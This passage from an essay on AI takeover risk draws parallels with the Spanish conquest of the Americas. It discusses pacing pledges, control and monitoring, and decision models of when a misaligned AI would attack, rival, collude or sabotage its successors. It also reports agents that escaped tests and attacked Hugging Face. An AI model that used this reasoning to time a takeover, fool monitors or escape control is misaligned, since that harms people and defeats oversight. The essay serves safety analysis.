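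Six weeks is 6% to 12% of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September, and so far the delay applies to only one company. He points out that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the delay is a substantial sacrifice for Anthropic, even if everyone else gains little from it.

Outsiders can't easily check the pause either. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had finished training one set of models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have anyway. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that nobody outside the company saw the original start date. But it also quotes the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares, which mentions a delay of "more than a month". A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably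 real.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. The waiting period is an experiment, and it exempts alignment and security work, so its effect depends heavily on how the company classifies its own research. Amodei wants Congress to go further by requiring audits, limiting how fast AI can improve itself, and ensuring that evaluators have nearly the same access as employees. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of this but suspects that a determined company could satisfy an auditor without much difficulty. He adds that companies that already admit evaluators have given them less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

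Governments have done less. The September accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, so they at least target what went wrong in July.

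Donald Trump has refused to slow AI development. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that he doesn't share the fear of losing control of AI and says nobody can slow it down. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that the new force, led by his director of national intelligence, also includes the vice-president and the treasury secretary. It is meant to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead. Alberto quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins" and reports a hostile reaction from China, where the *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The two governments have nevertheless agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents.

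In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Slowness is only part of the difficulty, because Trump has heard the warning and disagrees with it. American policy may change when the balance of power in Washington shifts in the new year.

AI companies are building the systems they may have to defend against, whereas no defender in the colonial cases was building its own attacker. Menelik weakened Italy's position with every rifle he bought, and he lost no income by refusing to let Ethiopia become a protectorate. An AI company that slows down risks losing customers to a rival, and a government that makes it slow down risks falling behind another country. Elon Musk supported Amodei's call to slow down but thought that research was unlikely to slow, according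 to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. That would reduce misuse by customers, but it would do little about a misaligned model at work inside its developer, and it would leave everyone else knowing less about what AI can do.

### The Aztec warrior and the gun

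Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superintelligence, doubt that expecting an attack would help much. As Johnson describes it, they argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an Aztec warrior could not have made sense of a gun before seeing one used. A warning would have sounded to him like a description of a stick that kills people when someone points it at them. They think we are in the same position with whatever technology a superintelligence would invent.

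Guns are an odd example for this argument, because the Mexica understood them fairly quickly. According to the Florentine Codex, warriors noticed that shot flew straight, so they stopped running in straight lines and dropped to the ground when a cannon was about to fire. Moctezuma's worst mistakes were political, and he could have avoided them without understanding gunpowder. If he had known what Cortés intended, he could have attacked the Spaniards while they were still on the beach.

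People can defend themselves against an AI without knowing how it would attack, by limiting what it has access to or declining to build it. This is a good defence against human-level AI, whose likely methods are familiar, such as hacking and persuasion. It is weaker against a superintelligence, which might get past the limits in a way nobody had considered. The Mexica also survived their first encounter with guns and could adapt before the next one, whereas people might not survive a first encounter with a superintelligence's weapons.

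The philosopher William MacAskill, whose review of the book Johnson summarises, expects AI's abilities to increase more gradually. People would then meet weaker systems first and could use them to help make the stronger ones safe. The events of 2026 partly support him, since the agents' actions were a serious warning but didn't cause a catastrophe. But the warning is less useful if much stronger systems arrive soon, and Amodei thinks progress has sped up drastically since the summer.

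### Plans that an AI can read

Moctezuma's council could deliberate without Cortés knowing what was said, but an AI can read what its developers publish. In July, some of the agents read the paper describing their test. A later model could learn about Control Room in training, before running under it, and might know which kinds of behaviour Control Room's monitors had missed.

Keeping everything secret would be worse, because outside researchers could not find the mistakes and companies could not learn from each other. Some defences also keep working after publication. Suppose a developer inspects a random 1% of a model's runs and announces this. The model still doesn't know which runs the inspectors will pick. If it reveals a plot in 300 of its runs, the chance that the inspectors miss all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This assumes that an inspector would recognise a plot on reading it, but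 a model that has studied the inspectors' methods may get better at disguising one.

The developer can therefore publish the general design but keep the details of particular tests private. It should also assume that a capable model knows the design, and check whether the defence still works. OpenAI already continuously looks for models running outside Control Room, which is the right sort of check, although no AI has yet made a determined attempt to get around it.

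### Kokotajlo's window

Defenders who recognise an attempt may still be too late to stop it. In the discussion of his article, Kokotajlo argued that a society is conquered once it has lost any realistic chance of driving the invaders out, even if the worst consequences take another century to arrive. He asked readers to imagine someone in the Americas in 1492 who hears about strangers from across the sea. He thought events had moved too quickly for people there to learn about the strangers, copy their weapons and unite against them.

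His critic replied that the Spaniards did not control most people until much later, and that they had less success against the Maya, who were more divided and so more resilient. Kokotajlo accepted much of this history but thought it missed the point, because slow control does not help people who can no longer resist. He is right, but it is hard to tell when the chance to resist disappeared.

The Mexica kept their chance to remain independent for longer than Kokotajlo's account suggests, since they could still drive Cortés from Tenochtitlan in June 1520. They lost it between then and the siege of 1521, as smallpox spread and subject towns changed sides. Tlaxcala fits his argument better. When its people were celebrating victory over their oldest enemy in August 1521, they may already have lost the chance to remain independent of Spain.

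A government could use AI to defeat a rival and only later find that it could not do without the AI. No known measurement would show in advance when it will become too late to stop the AI. But people can watch for some of the conditions that would make it too late, such as copies of the AI running on machines that the developer doesn't control, or essential services that would fail without it.

In September OpenAI could still stop its most capable models. As long as a developer can stop every copy of a model, it has a chance to correct a mistake. It can't count on getting clear proof of a takeover attempt before it loses that ability, so if it waits for proof, it may act too late. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to every model that advances the frontier, whether or not anyone has seen it misbehave. Two weeks might be enough to find a flaw in a human-level AI that hides its goals badly, but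 a superintelligence that hid them well could behave until the wait was over.

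## Failed attempts, rivals and timing

A developer that catches an AI in time can retrain or delete it, and that AI may never get a second try. By contrast, a failed Spanish expedition of conquest often left its men dead or ruined, but it hardly affected Spain, and somebody else could try again.

### Who paid for a failed expedition

Most expeditions were private businesses. Kicza (1992), in *Patterns in Early Spanish Overseas Expansion*, describes leaders who sold or mortgaged their property and borrowed from merchants and officials, so they usually set out in debt. Their men often bought their own supplies on credit. The crown took a fifth of any treasure they found, and if they found nothing, they and their investors could lose everything. Restall and Fernández-Armesto (2013), in *Los conquistadores*, call these men armed entrepreneurs and say the king usually gave them only a licence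 to invade.

Plenty of men were available for the next attempt. Colonists who had done well mostly stayed at home, so expeditions recruited new arrivals and men who had missed out on earlier rewards. According to Kicza, by the middle of the sixteenth century colonial authorities were regularly approving expeditions to remove surplus population. Governors who wanted these men gone had little to lose if an expedition did not return.

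Some failed expeditions still left a foothold. Most people on Pedro de Mendoza's expedition to the Río de la Plata died within a year from disease, hunger or attacks. The survivors fled upriver and founded the town of Asunción among the Guaraní, who wanted allies against the neighbours attacking them.

### How often expeditions failed

No accepted figure exists for how often European expeditions failed, but a rough count is possible for Florida. In the University of West Florida's *The Settlement of Spanish Florida*, the historian John Worth lists seven settlements that Europeans began between 1521 and 1566. Five were Spanish, and three of those lasted no more than about two years. His list leaves out the expeditions of Pánfilo de Narváez, Hernando de Soto and Luis Cáncer, which failed before settling anywhere. Including them, six of eight Spanish ventures failed (75%). Excluding Cáncer,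 a friar on an unarmed mission, five of seven failed (71%).

Florida had a reputation for disaster, so the failure rate elsewhere may have been lower. The rate also depends on what counts as failure. Gonzalo Jiménez de Quesada, who conquered the Muisca people of highland Colombia, is listed as a success, although three quarters of his 800 Spaniards died on the way there. His second big expedition, from 1569 to 1572, lost almost 500 Spaniards and some 1,500 indigenous people and achieved nothing, and he died in debt.

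Kokotajlo rejects the charge that Cortés and Pizarro are famous only because they won. He says the conquistadors did not have "many failed attempts and a few successes", because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two biggest in the Americas and both fell. He also says there were no other regions like the Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have tried and failed. When someone at his talk asked about failed conquistadors, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He added that Cortés and Pizarro had nearly ended the same way.

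His answer works for the two empires, but hunger doesn't explain Florida, where invaders with hundreds of soldiers, guns, horses and armour lost to the Timucua, Calusa, Apalachee and others, according to *The Western Invasion*. Juan Ponce de León died of wounds from one of these fights, and Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten in 1520, disappeared in the Gulf of Mexico (American Heritage's *The Tragic Dream Of Jean Ribaut*). The invaders of Florida failed repeatedly with much the same equipment that worked in Mexico, a short voyage away.

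The reason, Kicza suggests, is that the standard Spanish method, from the Canary Islands onwards, was to capture the local ruler and govern through him and the nobles below him. This worked badly against the desert, mountain and jungle peoples of the frontier. The Muisca had no emperor to capture, but they had rival chiefs for Jiménez de Quesada to play against each other, and enough food to keep his men for two years. Modern societies are more like Mexico than Florida in this respect, which is some reason to worry. But a critic in the discussion of Kokotajlo's article pointed out that the Portuguese achieved little in Japan and even less in China, both of which were populous and well organised.

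The way conquistadors wrote about their successes may be a bigger problem for Kokotajlo than the missing failures. Conquistadors had to report their services to the king, and they used these reports to ask for offices and pensions. Restall and Fernández-Armesto explain that they therefore played up the deeds of individual leaders and said little about African and indigenous fighters. Jiménez de Quesada complained that he had won more wealth for the crown than Cortés or Pizarro, but he wrote no letters as good as Cortés's. When Kokotajlo credits the conquerors' cunning, he is relying on a tradition that began with their own self-promotion.

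### Twenty tries or one

Repeated attempts can make success likely even when each attempt will probably fail. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If each try has a 5% chance and the defenders permit only one, the chance of success is 5%, but with twenty tries it rises to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

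Real attempts aren't independent. Defenders learn from earlier attempts, as Manco Inca did, and so do attackers. Pizarro had Cortés's example to follow. The attempts may also share an unknown weakness. Suppose it is equally likely that the defences stop everyone or that each try has a 10% chance of success. A single try still succeeds 5% of the time on average, but the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is now only 44%, because half the time all twenty are bound to fail.

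| Assumption | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| One try at 5% | 5% |
| Twenty independent tries at 5% | 64% |
| Twenty tries, with even odds that all are hopeless or that each has a 10% chance | 44% |
| Twenty tries, starting at 5%, with each failure halving the next one's chance | 10% |

The last row shows how much the defenders could gain by learning, assuming that they learn the right lesson each time and that the attackers learn nothing.

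### When other AIs remain

Deleting an AI protects people only from that AI, and only if no copy has escaped. An escaped copy would need a refuge, as Cortés did when he fled Tenochtitlan in June 1520.

Rival companies' models are a harder problem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that copies of one model will nearly always be aligned or misaligned together. He thinks this is also true, to a lesser degree, of successive generations of models and of models that different companies train in similar ways. A company might therefore fix a dangerous flaw in its own model while a competitor's model still has it. OpenAI withdrew the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, but agents were escaping from tests again within months.

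It is hard to get everyone to stop while anyone expects to gain by continuing. Half a century of failures persuaded Spain to stop trying to settle Florida. Philip II called off the effort in 1561, soon after making peace with France, according to *La Florida*. *The Western Invasion* dates his decision to 1562 and attributes it partly to native resistance. French Protestants then settled on the coast in 1562 and again in 1564. Their organiser, Gaspard de Coligny, had already backed a failed settlement in Brazil in 1555, as the archaeologist Chuck Meide notes. Philip responded in 1565 by sending a fleet that destroyed the French colony and founded St Augustine, which still exists.

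A failed takeover attempt could end one AI's chances and still leave people in danger from the next AI. Conquistadors were in a similar position, since Ponce de León gained nothing when other Spaniards later founded St Augustine.

### Miller's argument for an early strike

The economist James Miller thinks rivalry explains why Cortés attacked when he did. European power in the Americas was growing, and the Aztecs could not realistically have held out against a determined campaign in the long run. Cortés could have waited for better odds, but he wanted to be the man who conquered Mexico, and somebody else might have done it first. So he attacked while the Aztecs could still have beaten him, and with slightly worse luck he would have lost.

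Miller expects that AIs could face the same choice. Several groups of AIs might all be gaining power relative to people, while valuable things such as data centres are lightly defended. Whichever group seizes them first gains an advantage over the others but also starts a war with humanity, perhaps before the AIs are strong enough to win it. A group that expects to fall behind may strike anyway, especially if some humans will help. The first AI to attempt a takeover might therefore be one that people can defeat.

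The incentives Miller describes were real. Kicza says the king usually confirmed a successful leader as governor, even one who had repudiated his sponsor, because there was little else he could do. But arriving first didn't guarantee the governorship. Jiménez de Quesada reached Muisca territory before two other Spanish expeditions arrived in 1539, and after years of lawsuits the province went to the governor of Santa Marta instead. It is less clear that Cortés weighed the odds as Miller supposes, because Cortés knew very little about the empire he was attacking.

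An AI that was unsure of winning might use terror to make people submit, as Cortés did, while one that could win easily would have no need to. An early, weak attempt could therefore be easier to defeat but still very cruel. Miller says his argument assumes that alignment fails, that several AIs with different interests compete, that some of them see their position getting worse, and that no single AI suddenly leaps far ahead of the rest.

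### Takeover as a fight among AIs

The blogger titotal argues that rivalry between AIs would keep any one of them from quietly gathering strength for years, as AIs do in many takeover stories. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that AIs will be single-minded maximisers. In that case, an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips is a mortal enemy of one that wants to fill it with pencils, and of its own next version if the developers have adjusted the goal even slightly.

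His model multiplies the chance of defeating humanity by the chance of then beating the other AIs. Say the first chance starts at *p* and grows by a factor *a* each year until it reaches 100%. The number of evenly matched AIs starts at one and grows by a factor *b*. After *t* years, and until the first chance reaches its ceiling, an AI's overall chance is:

*p* × (*a*/*b*)ᵗ

If *a* is larger than *b*, waiting improves an AI's overall chance of taking over. For example, suppose its chance of defeating humanity starts at 1% and doubles every year, while the number of AIs grows by half every year. Defeating humanity becomes certain after about 6.6 years, but by then there are nearly 15 AIs, so the overall chance is about 7%. Any further delay lowers it. A riskier plan could be better if it were ready sooner. A 50% chance of defeating humanity after three years would give an overall chance of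 about 15%.

If the two growth rates are swapped, the overall chance falls from the first day, to 0.75% after one year. The AI should then attack at once, however poor its odds. Oddly, this makes slow-improving AIs the most desperate. titotal, who thinks taking over the world is very hard, expects this to be the usual case. He predicts a series of doomed attacks, with AIs sabotaging their successors and informing on each other to win people's trust, which would give people plenty of warning.

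He doesn't find all of this reassuring. An AI could try to gain time by arranging for a rival to commit a moderately deadly attack, so that frightened governments would slow the development of new systems. AIs might also pool their knowledge and attack together, which he considers the worst outcome for people. He doubts such an alliance would last, because each member would plan to betray the others before they betrayed it.

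The model depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes everything. For an AI that values twice the resources exactly twice as much, a one-in-fifteen chance of the whole world is worth the same as a guaranteed fifteenth of it, and a peaceful division also avoids the damage of a war. Such AIs would have much less reason to fight, though they would still have a reason to hurry, since each newcomer would reduce their share.

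### Whether AIs would cooperate better than conquistadors

Kokotajlo expects rival AIs to coordinate well, but the Spaniards won without being especially good at coordinating. Narváez told the local people that Cortés was a fugitive. This is the kind of informing on a rival that titotal predicts, but Cortés defeated Narváez before Moctezuma could benefit from it.

A commenter who shares Kokotajlo's view compares AIs to the European powers, which fought each other constantly and still divided up much of the world between them. In 1900 eight powers sent troops to China to put down the Boxer Rebellion, although several of them were at war with each other 14 years later. Outsiders could not rely on divisions among the Europeans to keep them safe. The commenter also suggests, with less confidence, that AIs might settle their own conflicts almost bloodlessly, because the side that saw it was losing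 would give in and keep a smaller share of influence.

The European powers had governments that could sign treaties and punish anyone who broke them. It is unclear what would enforce a bargain between AIs. In titotal's example, two AIs that both wait score 50 each, while one that betrays the other scores 51 and leaves its victim with 10. If both attack, they get 20 each. Betrayal gains only one point, so even a small penalty would make it better to keep the bargain if each AI expected the other to keep it. He replies that only another AI could impose the penalty, and that AI would have its own plans.

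Carlsmith distinguishes between AIs that cooperate because they want the same thing and AIs that cooperate because they have made a deal. Even copies of one model might need a deal if each wanted power for itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face all wanted to pass the same test and had nothing to divide afterwards, so we can learn little from their cooperation about how rivals would bargain.

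People could also lose control without the AIs forming an alliance. If one company's AI went rogue and people turned to another company's AI for help, they might lose control of that one too.

### When an AI would take the risk

Miller and titotal both ask when an AI would attack. Carlsmith has worked out the conditions for this more carefully, first in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* and then in a later essay. The AI must be able to make plans, act on them consistently, and include takeover among the plans it considers. It must also care about some outcome in the world, over a long enough period for a takeover to succeed and be useful. An AI that only wants to finish a coding task in the next ten minutes has no reason to take over the world.

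Even then, the AI has to prefer the attempt to the best thing it could do without going rogue. Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who thinks she would have a 50% chance of succeeding if she tried to steal $10 million from her company. Whether she tries depends on how much she would enjoy the money while on the run, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how happy she is in her job.

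His account translates into a simple formula. Let *V* be the value to the AI of a successful takeover, minus whatever it dislikes about the steps needed to get there. Let *F* be how bad a failed attempt would be and *S* the value of its best permitted alternative. With a probability of success *p*, the AI should attack if *pV* − (1 − *p*)*F* is greater than *S*, which means:

*p* > (*S* + *F*) / (*V* + *F*)

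Suppose *V* is 100, *F* is 50 and *S* is 20. The AI then needs at least a 47% chance of success to attempt a takeover. If failure did it no harm (*F* = 0), 20% would be enough. If its permitted alternative were worth 60 (*S* = 60), it would need 73%. A human-level AI with a 5% chance would not make the attempt in any of these cases.

But if the developer will delete the AI anyway, and a failed attempt could lead to nothing worse, then *S* equals −*F* and the threshold drops to zero. The AI might as well try, however slim its chances. Cortés was in something like this position. His expedition was illegal, so he faced arrest if he gave up but could become governor if he won. This suggests that developers should be careful about threatening deletion. The threat deters an AI with a good alternative, but it gives one that expects deletion anyway a reason to try. Storing retired models, and treating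 an AI that admits to misbehaviour less harshly than one that hides it, would give AIs more to lose from a failed attempt.

The formula assumes that the AI estimates its chances fairly well. An overconfident AI could attack when it should wait, and the conquistadors who died in Florida presumably expected to win.

For a superintelligence that could take over easily, *p* is close to 1, so its dislike of failure no longer matters and it attacks whenever *V* is greater than *S*. With many routes to power, it could probably also find one that broke none of its rules. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk depend heavily on this case, where even a slight preference for power is enough. He is fairly hopeful that people can avoid giving any single AI such a large advantage. He is less hopeful about groups of AIs, because people will probably need powerful AIs to restrain other powerful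 AIs, and the ones doing the restraining might join the takeover.
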